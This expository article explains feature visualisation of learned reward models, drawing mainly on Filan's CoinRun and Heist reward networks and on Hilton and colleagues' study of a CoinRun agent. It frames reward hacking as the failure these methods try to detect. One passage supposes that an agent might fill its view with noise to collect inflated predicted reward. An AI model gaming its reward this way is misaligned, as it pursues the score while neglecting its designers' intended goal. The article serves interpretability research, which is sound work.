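# Feature visualisation for reward models in reinforcement learning

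## Reward models and the search for inputs they score highly

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For many tasks, nobody can write a rule that computes the right reward, so researchers use examples or human judgements to train a neural network to predict it. This network is called a reward model, or learned reward function. Researchers then train the system to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

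Feature visualisation constructs an input, usually an image, that strongly activates a chosen part of a neural network, so that a person can get an idea of what that part responds to. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers. Applied to a reward model, it produces a situation with a very high (or very low) predicted reward, which a person can compare with what the designers meant to reward. A mismatch is a warning sign of reward hacking, in which a system obtains high predicted reward through behaviour that people do not want.

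### The basic terms, in one game

In the doctoral dissertation *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained reward models on CoinRun, a platform video game made for reinforcement learning research. The player moves a small figure towards a coin at the end of the level. The game ends when the figure reaches the coin, or earlier if it jumps onto an enemy or into lava. The step on which the figure reaches the coin earns a reward of 10, and every other step earns 0.

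The state *s* is where the figure, the coin, the enemies and the walls are at one moment in the game. The agent, which is the system playing the game, receives only an observation, here a picture of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the figure. An enemy outside the picture is part of the state but not the observation, though studies of reward models often write *s* for both. An action *a* is a combination of keys, such as "down" and "left" together. A transition (*s*, *a*, *s′*) is one step of play, made up of an observation, the action taken and the next observation. A trajectory is a sequence of successive transitions.

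A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines it as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. A rollout is a record of what happens when the agent follows the policy.

The reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) belongs to a single transition. A value function, by contrast, estimates all the reward still to come from a state:

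$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the middle of a CoinRun level, the reward for the next step is 0. If the agent is certain to touch the coin 200 steps later and γ is 0.999, the value of the same state is about 8.2. This difference affects how to interpret a visualisation. An image that maximises a value function may reasonably show an open path with no coin in reach, whereas an image that maximises a CoinRun reward model should show the figure touching the coin.

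### Two ways to train a reward model

Regression is the simpler way, and it needs transitions whose true reward is already known. The network receives a transition and outputs a prediction $\hat{R}$, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{R}(s_i, a_i, s'_i) - r_i\right)^2$$

Filan used about a million CoinRun transitions, recorded from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Only 0.93% of them had a reward, so a network that always predicted the average reward would have an error of 0.92 without learning anything about coins. His networks took in each transition's two observations and output a predicted reward for each possible action.

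In some other studies, the reward model takes only the next observation as input, which is enough if the image shows whether the agent has just scored.

Regression on true rewards is mostly used in research, since anyone who has the true reward could train the agent on it directly. It is useful as a test because any faults in the resulting reward model cannot come from human labels. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models this way in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, expecting more faithful results than noisy and biased human data would give.

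Learning from preferences removes the need for a known reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person marked one clip as better, called the two equally good, or declined to compare them. No one had to put a number on anything. The reward model still outputs a number for every step, and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the choices. If σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

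$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where *o* is an observation and the sums run over the steps of each clip. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the recorded choices, which means that it raises the probability of the choices people really made. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins. Clips with total predicted rewards of 3 and 1, for instance, give a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, for the first. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people go on making some mistakes however obvious the better clip is.

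Their system ran in a loop. The policy produced new behaviour, people compared clips of it, the reward model was refitted to all comparisons so far, and the policy trained further on the predicted rewards. Each experiment with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Fresh comparisons also kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so totals of 103 and 101 give the same 88% as totals of 3 and 1. As Lambert notes, adding one constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so the zero point of a preference-trained reward model is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero for this reason. If a visualisation produces a strange image with a predicted reward of 50, a reader can't interpret that number without knowing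 what the model predicts for ordinary images. For a CoinRun network trained by regression, the reader can compare the prediction with 10, the most that any real transition earns.

The Bradley-Terry method is still standard. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each user. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm with labels from a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) instead of a human. For chatbots, the same formula compares two answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole.

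### Why inspect the reward model as well as the policy

Researchers commonly judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the rollouts. Michaud and colleagues point out that a bad rollout does not show what caused it. If a CoinRun agent paces up and down at the start of the level, its reward model may give no reward for the coin, or the reward model may be correct and the agent may never have found its way to the coin during training. The two problems produce the same behaviour but need different fixes.

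Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, add two problems with checking a learned reward by training a policy on it. Training a policy in a complex environment takes a lot of computation, and comparing several candidate rewards means repeating it for each one. Also, one reason to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour directly is to reuse it in environments that work differently, and nobody can train and test a policy in all of them. Measuring the numerical distance between the learned reward and the true one would avoid both problems, but it requires the true reward, and people use reward learning when they don't have it.

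Michaud and colleagues' second argument is that the objective is simpler to describe than the behaviour that achieves it. They borrow an illustration from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor to an unfamiliar city is being driven to the airport by a friend and can predict where the drive will end without being able to predict any of the turns. They expect the gap to widen, because agents will become more capable and their policies more intricate, while the complexity of human objectives will stay constant or grow slowly. If so, it may be easier to find a mistaken objective in the reward model than in the policy trained on it.

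This is plausible for CoinRun, where one sentence can describe the objective but not good play. As a general claim it is a conjecture, which the paper does not measure. Even when the objective is as simple as "touch the coin", a network with millions of weights may compute roughly the right rewards in a complicated way, or in a simple way that is wrong. Michaud and colleagues give an example of a simple but wrong reward model. A system learns to drive from a human whose dashboard shows a light whenever the car brakes, and it comes to reward braking when the light is on. The light is correlated with the reward but does not cause the driver to brake. Inspecting the reward model should reveal this kind of error before anyone trains a policy on it.

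Inspecting the policy is still useful even after inspecting the reward. Imperfect optimisation can produce a bad policy from a correct reward, and this problem can be found only by inspecting the policy.

One could also try to make the reward readable from the start, for example by learning it as a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no tests. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) cautions that such readable forms can reduce performance, which is a reason to use methods that explain a trained network as it is.

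### The search, step by step

Feature visualisation is one of these methods. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) describes its basic form for image classifiers. This form relies on a neural network's output being differentiable with respect to its input. For the output neuron of a CoinRun reward model, it works as follows.

1. Choose an action and fill both observations with random noise. Two colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels come to 24,576 numbers.
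2. Run the network on them and read off the predicted reward.
3. Compute the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to the input. This gives, for every one of those numbers, how fast the predicted reward would rise if the number went up slightly.
4. Move every number a little in the direction that raises the reward, and go back to step 2, typically some hundreds of times.

Writing *x* for the input and η for the size of the step, each round computes

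$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \hat{R}(x)$$

The network's weights stay fixed during the search. Ordinary training also uses gradients, but it holds the inputs fixed and changes the weights. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it leads to an input with very low predicted reward.

The procedure works for any neuron or group of neurons, but classifiers require some care in choosing the target. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising a classifier's raw class scores than by maximising its final probabilities. They suggest this may be because the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to reduce the evidence for everything else. A reward model avoids this problem because it predicts a single number and has no other classes to suppress.

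A saliency map also uses a gradient, but it needs an existing input, such as a real transition. The method computes how strongly each pixel affects the predicted reward and displays the result as a heat map over the picture. The simplest version does the calculation in step 3 above once and leaves the picture unchanged. The map shows where the network is sensitive to small changes in that transition, but it cannot show a situation that is not among the inputs supplied.

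Picking out the highest-scoring examples from a dataset is easier still, and every result is a real situation. But features of real situations are often correlated. In CoinRun, the figure is always at the centre of the picture, and the coin normally stands in front of the wall that closes the level. The top-scoring transitions will therefore show figure, coin and wall together, whichever of them the network relies on. An optimised input can in principle separate them, since the search favours adding a wall only if that raises the score. Olah and colleagues make this their main argument for optimisation. They also acknowledge that a dataset has the advantage of supplying varied examples at many levels of activation, while a simple search returns one extreme case.

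### Networks that produce plausible inputs

Without constraints, the search tends to produce an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns that never occur in real life but make the network respond strongly. Mild remedies include penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and shifting the image slightly at random before each step. A stronger remedy is to use a generative model, a second network that has learned from data what plausible inputs look like, and either search only among the inputs it can produce or penalise implausible ones. Three kinds of generative model are commonly used.

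An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), training also keeps the codes close to a simple random distribution, so that a code drawn from that distribution usually decodes into a plausible input.

A basic generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator and a discriminator but no encoder. The generator turns a random latent code into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer reliably tell them apart.

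A diffusion model learns to predict noise of varying strength that has been added to real examples. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. The starting noise is normally as large as the image (or a compressed version of it), so there is no short code to search over. Instead, a reward model's gradient can steer the image as the noise is removed.

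## CoinRun reward networks visualised without a learned prior

Filan ran this kind of search on his CoinRun reward models with only the mild remedies and no generative model. The optimised inputs produced predicted rewards more than a hundred times the game's maximum reward, and they did not clearly show a figure touching a coin. But they suggested further tests, which exposed specific errors in networks that had looked accurate.

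### The three networks

Filan's recordings contained 9,925 CoinRun trajectories, 93.6% of which ended at the coin. He trained on 900,173 transitions and kept 100,019 for testing. One network, trained for 15 epochs (passes through the training data), had a mean squared error of 0.046 on the test data. A second, trained for 40 epochs, had an error of 0.038. Both are about 95% below the error of 0.92 from always predicting the average reward. Missing a coin altogether gives a squared error of 100, so a network that missed about one coin in twenty and made no other mistake would also score 0.046. Results varied considerably between training runs, and Filan needed several runs to get these two networks.

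A third network learned the reward of Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects coloured keys, opens matching locks and earns 10 for reaching a diamond. The recorded policy reached the diamond in only 20.3% of its 3,007 episodes. Filan therefore discarded about 95% of the unrewarded transitions, and 0.46% of the remaining transitions had a reward. The network's test error was 0.012, compared with 0.4 for guessing the average.

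All three networks have the same design, which Filan deliberately made larger than necessary so that they would have room to represent whatever mattered. The two observations pass through five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the picture and records how strongly each one responds at each position. The layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, the same numbers as in the image classifier AlexNet, and each filter covers 3 by 3 positions of the layer before it. The network then averages each of the last 256 filter responses over the whole picture. A weighted sum of these averages gives the predicted reward for each action:

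$$\hat{R}_a(x) = b_a + \frac{1}{64 \times 64}\sum_{p} w_a \cdot h(x_p)$$

Here *p* runs over the 4,096 positions in the picture, $h(x_p)$ is the list of 256 responses at position *p*, and $x_p$ is the patch of the two observations that can affect those responses. Five layers of 3 by 3 filters make this patch 11 by 11 pixels. The predicted reward is therefore an average of 4,096 local scores, each of which depends on a small patch. The network can't directly compare distant parts of the picture, and except near the edges, a patch's score doesn't depend on where the patch lies. Both limits follow from the network's design rather than from what it learns, and they help explain several of Filan's results.

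### Searching from random waves

The first search built its inputs from nothing, and it adjusted waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and the strengths of these waves are its Fourier components. Filan drew the starting strengths at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He then changed them over 512 steps with Adam, a common form of gradient search that adapts the step size for each number. Before each evaluation, the program shifted the picture by a random amount of up to 8 pixels vertically and horizontally. If *z* stands for the wave strengths, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the conversion of waves into pixels and $T_\delta$ for a random shift, the search looks for

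$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\hat{R}_a\left(T_\delta\, \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)\right)\right]$$

Both devices come from *Feature Visualization*, and both constrain the search only weakly. Using waves changes how the search reaches the highest-scoring images, since each step now alters patterns across the whole picture, but it does not change which images those are. The article leaves open whether using waves restricts the result or only speeds up the search. Gradient descent seems to keep improving the longer it runs, so waves may only produce the same result sooner. However, they seem to reduce the fine, noisy patterns when all other remedies are switched off.

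Random shifts penalise patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's filters, because an input has to keep its high score when it moves. They can't have constrained the search much on Filan's networks, where the score is averaged over all positions and hardly changes when the picture moves. *Feature Visualization* also traces part of the noise in optimised images to layers that skip or merge positions. Filan's networks have no such layers, so the noise in his images needs another explanation.

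He ran one search per action. For the 15-epoch network, the predicted rewards ranged from about 200 to 1,200, with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 240, whereas no real transition earns more than 10. The pictures looked largely random, but high-contrast shapes appeared in the same places in both observations, and their colours changed from pink and yellow in the first to cyan in the next.

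The averaging in the last layer helps explain how the predicted rewards can get so large. When the figure touches the coin, the evidence takes up a small part of the picture, yet the average over all 4,096 positions must be about 10. If that part covers a tenth of the positions and the rest contribute nothing, the local scores within it must average about 100. A picture with equally strong patches everywhere would therefore have a predicted reward of 100, and the search can also find patches that score higher than any real coin.

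Filan tested two simple explanations of the pictures. The first was that the network responded to any change from pink to cyan, but it did not predict a high reward for a plain pink observation followed by a plain cyan one. The second was that it responded to the overall mix of colours, regardless of their arrangement. When he randomly shuffled the pixels of the optimised inputs, the predicted reward typically fell from several hundred to between 2 and 18. Most of the predicted reward therefore depended on the arrangement, but the shuffled inputs still often scored as high as a real coin.

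### Searching from real transitions

The second search started from real transitions with a predicted reward of about 10 and adjusted their pixels directly, again with Adam and random shifts. Filan hoped the first changes would show which parts of the picture mattered to the network's reward prediction. A fuzzy patch appeared around the figure and the coin, became more brightly coloured, and spread until random-looking pixels filled nearly the whole picture.

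Since the figure is always in the centre, the patch might have formed there because of the position, and not because of the figure or the coin. Filan repeated the search from edited pictures in which he had moved the figure and the coin to the left. The patch formed around them in their new place. One example of each kind went as follows:

| Search steps | Predicted reward, real transition | Predicted reward, figure and coin moved left |
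|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 50 | 25 |
| 16 | 96 | 46 |
| 32 | 158 | 125 |
| 64 | 229 | 130 |
| 128 | 1,401 | 1,217 |

After 128 steps, both pictures had more pink and yellow in the first observation and more cyan in the next, much like the inputs built from random waves. Two quite different starting points led to similar patterns, which suggests that the patterns reflect the network rather than the starting noise.

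The patch's location is good evidence that the network responds to the region where the figure and the coin meet, but weaker evidence of what the network computes there. The search begins in that region because gradients tend to be large where a network already responds strongly, but it then replaces the figure and the coin with something that scores higher. A person who saw only the final picture could not have guessed that the reward was related to coins.

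### Random noise as a test input

Since the optimised inputs looked like noise, Filan tried giving the networks actual noise. He drew each colour value of each pixel independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. With these settings, about six values in ten end up at one of the two extremes. In one version of the test the two observations were different noise images, and in the other they were the same image. The table gives means and standard deviations over 100 random images, counting the prediction for each action separately:

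| Network | Two different noise images | One noise image used twice |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, 15 epochs | 7.3 ± 6.3 | 9.9 ± 6.2 |
| CoinRun, 40 epochs | 40.1 ± 15.5 | 70.5 ± 19.4 |
| Heist | 85.2 ± 25.2 | 3.0 ± 3.7 |

The CoinRun network trained for 40 epochs had a lower test error than the other CoinRun network, but its predictions for noise were several times higher. Test error measures accuracy on transitions like those in the training data. No CoinRun transition looks like noise, so longer training provided no examples that would correct these predictions. The Heist network predicted high rewards mainly when one noise image changed to another. In CoinRun, a repeated image scored higher than a changing one, so a sudden change cannot explain the high predictions there.

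Filan considers an agent that acts on such a reward model. If the agent could fill its own view with noise, it might do so and neglect everything else, because noise would give it more predicted reward than coins. An agent in CoinRun cannot produce noise, so the error would do no harm there. It would matter if someone reused the reward model in a setting where the agent can do more.

### Coins moved by hand

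Noise is an extreme test, so Filan also wanted inputs that looked more like the game. He took 16 real transitions in which the figure reached the coin and edited them in an image editor. In one set, he moved the figure and the coin to the left, away from the wall at the end of the level. In the other, he placed the coin above the figure, so that the figure jumps up to reach it. The figure still reaches the coin in both sets, so Filan counts the correct reward as 10.

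| Transitions | 15 epochs | 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.7 ± 1.3 | 9.7 ± 0.6 |
| Figure and coin moved left | 6.0 ± 3.3 | 7.6 ± 2.6 |
| Coin above the figure | 0.15 ± 0.51 | 0.3 ± 1.1 |

Moving the figure and the coin left tested whether the networks depend on the nearby wall or on where the pair appears in the picture. The networks' design makes dependence on position unlikely, unless the pair ended up close to the edge. The networks more likely respond to the changed surroundings, which include the missing wall and the pixels that fill the pair's old place. A reward model that gives less reward for a coin without a wall beside it has partly learned a feature of the level's layout. Michaud and colleagues likewise found, in other environments, that learned rewards often rely on incidental features of the surroundings.

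Placing the coin above the figure had a far larger effect. The networks treated nearly all of these transitions as ordinary steps with no reward. Filan concludes that the networks cannot be both representing the distance between figure and coin and using it properly, since that distance would be enough to get these cases right. The edit does not narrow down the cause further, because it changed the objects' arrangement, the coin's height above the ground and the figure's position in the picture all at once. Any of these changes might have produced transitions the networks could not handle.

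Before settling on these edits, Filan tried many others on a smaller network that took in a single observation. He removed the coin, removed the figure, replaced the coin with an enemy, scattered many coins over the screen, extended the platform beyond the coin in place of the wall, and painted large parts of the background in the coin's colours. Most of these edits did not fool the smaller network. The published failures therefore do not show that every small edit breaks a CoinRun reward model, and the unsuccessful edits are evidence against some of the crudest explanations, such as that the network only measures how much of the image is coin-coloured.

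The coin-above-figure failure differs from everything the searches had found because the predicted reward is too low. A search for high predicted rewards moves away from such inputs. Reversing the search would not help much either, because it would look for the lowest output the network can produce, while the faulty prediction is about 0. That is also the correct prediction for more than 99% of ordinary transitions, so the mistake cannot be recognised from the output alone. To find it, someone has to construct a situation that deserves a reward and notice that the network predicts none.

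The same limit applies to showing people real observations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) analyses reward networks for Atari games by picking out the observations with the highest and lowest predicted reward. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the observation with the lowest predicted reward shows an enemy shot destroying the player's ship. That low score makes sense, but a success that the network wrongly scored as average would not be picked out.

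The two kinds of error also affect training differently. An agent learns to seek out a worthless input that is rewarded too highly, if it can reach that input, but it has no reason to pursue a kind of success that is rewarded too little. An agent trained on Filan's networks might learn to collect coins at the end of a platform and ignore a coin directly overhead.

### Looking for the distance inside the networks

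Filan next checked whether the networks represented the distance between the figure and the coin at all. For each layer, he averaged each filter's responses over the picture and, keeping the network fixed, fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those averages that predicts the distance. If a probe predicts the distance well, the layer holds that information in an easily usable form. He compared the probes with guessing the average distance and with probes fitted to an untrained network, because even random filters carry some information about a picture.

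The coin is out of view for most of a level, so he capped the distance at the largest value it could have with the coin still on the screen. He also fitted separate probes to the 39,492 transitions in which the coin was less than 6 game units away. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted distance:

| Source of the prediction | All transitions | Coin within 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average | 17.2 | 1.83 |
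| Untrained network, third layer | 16.9 | 1.85 |
| 15-epoch network, third layer | 11.4 | 0.86 |
| 15-epoch network, fifth layer | 17.1 | 1.82 |
| 40-epoch network, third layer | 11.6 | 0.88 |
| 40-epoch network, fifth layer | 17.1 | 1.83 |

The third layer contains some imprecise information about the distance, but this is gone by the fifth layer, from which the network computes the reward. Probes for the squared distance and the inverse distance did no better overall. In the Heist network, probes for the squared distance to the diamond also beat the baselines only modestly, with an error of about 1,200 at best, compared with 1,900 for guessing the average.

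Filan points out that a network could use some unusual function of the distance, which a probe for the distance itself would miss, so poor probe results do not prove that the distance is absent. He therefore built a simpler task in which the network has to work out distances. Each image contained two red, two blue and two green dots, and the label was the average distance between dots of the same colour. One network trained on 900,000 of these images had a test error of 0.0052, against 0.0166 for guessing the average label. Probes for the three separate distances had an error of 0.0236 in its last hidden layer, against 0.0498 for guessing. Even on this task, probing cut the error by only about half, roughly as in the third layer of the CoinRun networks when the coin was near. The dots networks were not very accurate themselves, and Filan suggests that this may explain the imprecise probes.

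The CoinRun probes are also hard to interpret because each response in the third layer depends on only 7 by 7 pixels, too few to contain both the figure and a distant coin. Anything the probe picks up must come from indirect signs, possibly including how much of the closing wall is in view as the figure approaches the end. The network can also predict the reward without measuring long distances, since the reward depends only on contact. The edited transitions are therefore stronger evidence than the probes. They show a wrong output for an input whose correct reward is clear, regardless of how the network stores its information.

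### Training on the optimised inputs

Filan tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs constructed to make it fail. He searched for inputs whose predicted rewards were far too high, added them to the training data with a reward of 0, and trained the network again, but found this hard to do reliably. An input with a predicted reward of 100 and a label of 0 contributes a squared error of 10,000, which can outweigh the errors on ordinary examples. Filan hypothesised that these large errors made the network forget what it had already learned. He also tried the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, but those attempts failed too.

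One scheme did produce a successful run, which lasted ten epochs. From the fifth epoch onwards, Filan added new optimised inputs amounting to 0.1% of the training data each time. He made them by taking the transitions with the highest rewards and running 16 steps of the search. He also limited the size of each weight update so that no single batch could change the network too much.

The resulting network almost always predicted a reward of about 0 for random noise. Searches from random waves also ended at about 0. However, the hidden units in these networks output zero and pass no gradient back to the picture whenever their total input is negative. Filan thinks this probably happened here. If so, the searches had no gradient to follow from their starting points, and their results do not show that high-scoring noise no longer exists.

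Searches from real transitions still worked. New optimised inputs made at the end of training had a mean squared error of 436, which corresponds to a typical predicted reward of about 21. The same 16 steps on the original 15-epoch network produced a typical predicted reward of about 100. Some of the new pictures were also easier to recognise, with yellow pixels where the coin had been and a bluish-white smear resembling the figure landing on it.

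Filan labelled every optimised input 0, assuming that none showed the figure reaching the coin. This is safe only while the inputs are nonsense. Once the search starts producing more realistic pictures of the figure on the coin, the label may be wrong, and further training would penalise the network for a correct prediction.

The errors on the edited transitions remained. The newly trained network predicted an average reward of 8.9 for the unedited transitions, 4.6 for those with the figure and coin moved left, and 0.03 for those with the coin above the figure. None of the added inputs could have corrected this last error, since all of them trained the network to lower its predictions. The distance probes did not improve either. With the coin nearby, the third-layer probe had an error of 1.22, compared with 0.86 for the original 15-epoch network. The new network also had a higher error on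 ordinary test data (0.109 against 0.046), so some of its weaknesses may come from less successful training in general.

### Why a study of a CoinRun agent used real observations instead

Hilton and colleagues met the same difficulty four years before Filan's dissertation, in *Understanding RL Vision*, an article about an agent that plays CoinRun. They trained one convolutional network for about 2 billion steps to produce both the agent's policy and its value function. The coin is the only reward in the game, so the value function estimates the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step.

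Hilton and colleagues started from noise and searched for images that activate the hidden layers, but found only featureless clouds of colour, except in the first layer. They increased and decreased the random shifts, penalised the most extreme colours, and tried other targets for the search. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, added noise to its training images, and briefly tried adversarial training. None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

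They think this is because CoinRun requires little visual ability. The game uses a limited set of drawings, so a network can recognise a coin or a buzzsaw (a spinning blade that ends the game) from a small pattern of pixels. This shortcut works on the narrow range of pictures that the game produces, but a search from noise covers the much larger range of all possible pictures, where the shortcut's response is unpredictable. The explanation fits Filan's reward networks well, because they were accurate on real transitions but gave meaningless pictures high scores.

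Earlier work on Atari games had given mixed results. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) applied the same kind of search to agents trained with different algorithms. In the submarine game Seaquest, one output of the Rainbow agent represented the probability of a low-reward outcome, and the image for that output seemed to show the seabed and the positions of submarines. For the DQN agent, whose outputs estimate total future reward, neither maximising nor minimising gave an interpretable image. A similar search can therefore succeed or fail on the same game, depending on what the network learned to predict and how. Such and colleagues suggested constraining the search with a generative model of game frames. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) did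 this after its own searches from noise often produced "fooling examples".

Hilton and colleagues used real observations instead of synthetic images. They ran a few thousand observations through the network and used a statistical method to group the filters of a hidden layer into a small number of features. For each feature, they displayed the patches of the observations that activated it most. Several features had a clear subject, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

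To find out how these features affected the value function, they used attribution, which divides a network's output among the things that contributed to it. Their method, integrated gradients, gradually raises the activations of a hidden layer from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each one on the output. If *A*(*x*) is the list of activations for an observation *x*, and *F* is the part of the network that turns them into a value, the attribution is

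$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\left(\alpha A(x)\right) d\alpha$$

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The entries add up to the difference between the predicted value and the value that the network would give with all these activations at zero. A positive entry raises the estimated chance of finishing the level, as a visible coin usually does, and a negative entry lowers it, as a buzzsaw usually does.

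This method found specific mistakes. At one point, the value function rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall and activated the coin feature. At another point, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw feature.

Hilton and colleagues also tested whether their labels were right. They changed the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature and had the agent play 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes hardly changed, so the feature evidently helped the agent detect buzzsaws. The edited agent must still have had some other way of detecting them, because the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible. Filan's optimised images never led to such a test, because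 nobody could identify a feature in them worth removing.

Real observations can also mislead, because the display picks the most extreme examples, and an object that contributes only a little to a feature can appear in all of them. One feature in *Understanding RL Vision* is labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and buzzsaws appear in all of its example patches, but the agent often uses it for platforms when no buzzsaw is visible. Similarly, a feature that responds to coins does not establish what the agent is pursuing, even if the feature raises the value function. In later experiments on altered levels, a CoinRun agent headed for the end of the level rather than the coin.

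Real observations could not have shown that a network predicts a reward of 70 for noise, because the game never produces noise. Hilton and colleagues learned which objects affected the value function in ordinary play, while Filan learned that his reward models failed on unusual inputs, but not how they computed the reward. A later paper, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also used attribution to compare five CoinRun agents, and reports that agents with a built-in reward for curiosity developed more focused attention than a DQN agent.

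### Varied levels and interpretable features

Hilton and colleagues found nearly all their interpretable features in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where the features corresponded to objects. Features in the lower and higher layers were much harder to interpret. CoinRun's levels vary in how their objects are arranged, but the game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few fixed rules of play. This led to their diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. The reasoning is that a network can memorise a few repeated cases but has to learn something general from many different ones, and people are more likely to recognise what is general.

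They tested the idea by training agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged independently how interpretable eight features of each agent were, without being told the number of levels. Averaged over the agents and the researchers, the results include the following:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
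| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Agents that performed better on new levels also had more interpretable features, although the two measures did not rise together between 100 and 1,000 training levels. The judgements of interpretability were subjective: for one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher considered 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value function, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Under the hypothesis, the added visual variety when they retrained on randomly generated artwork should have helped the search from noise, but it did not. They suggest that what counts as enough variety may depend on what the task requires.

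The hypothesis would explain the failure with the coin above the figure. Filan's training data covered thousands of trajectories, but CoinRun varies the route to the coin far more than the final contact, which normally happens in front of the closing wall. A reward model can therefore get almost every training example right by recognising that one arrangement, without a general feature for touching a coin from any direction. Training reward models on levels with coins in many places, and then repeating Filan's edits, would test this.

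## How a generative model restricts the search to plausible inputs

Filan found high-scoring noise that CoinRun never displays. A generative model can exclude such noise by limiting the search to pictures that resemble the game. Researchers developed this technique on image classifiers, with a neuron's activation as the target, but it works the same way when the target is a predicted reward. It makes the pictures far easier to recognise, but some of what they show may come from the generative model rather than the network under study.

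### Searching over codes instead of pixels

The best-known early version is by Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*. The main network they studied was CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjusted the code *z* that a generator *G* turns into a picture. If *a*(*x*) is the activation of the chosen neuron for a picture *x*, the search looks for

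$$\max_z \; a(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert$$

The second term penalises codes with large values. Nguyen and colleagues found that a small weight worked best (λ = 0.005).

In each step, the generator turns the current code into a picture and the classifier computes the neuron's activation. The gradient then runs back through the classifier to the pixels, and from there through the generator to the code. Only the code changes, and the gradient with respect to it is

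$$\nabla_z\, a(G(z)) = J_G(z)^\top \, \nabla_x a(x), \qquad x = G(z)$$

where $J_G(z)$ is a table of how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. The factor $\nabla_x a(x)$ is the same pixel gradient that an ordinary search follows. Multiplying by $J_G(z)^\top$ removes every part of it that the generator cannot produce by changing the code slightly. If the generator cannot draw fine noise, the search can't add any.

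The generator came from earlier work by Dosovitskiy and Brox, who trained it to reconstruct images from CaffeNet's activations at a chosen layer. Nguyen and colleagues compare the setup to an autoencoder, with CaffeNet up to that layer as the fixed encoder and the generator as the decoder. The generator is trained to produce images that match the originals pixel by pixel, that produce similar activations in a middle layer of CaffeNet, and that a discriminator can't tell from real photographs.

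Unlike in a basic GAN, the codes come from real photographs, and the training doesn't determine which other codes are reasonable, so Nguyen and colleagues had to set bounds themselves. They ran a separate set of photographs through the encoder, measured how much each number in the code varied, and kept each number between 0 and three standard deviations during the search. This improved the pictures substantially, but because it limits each number separately, it still allows combinations that no photograph would produce.

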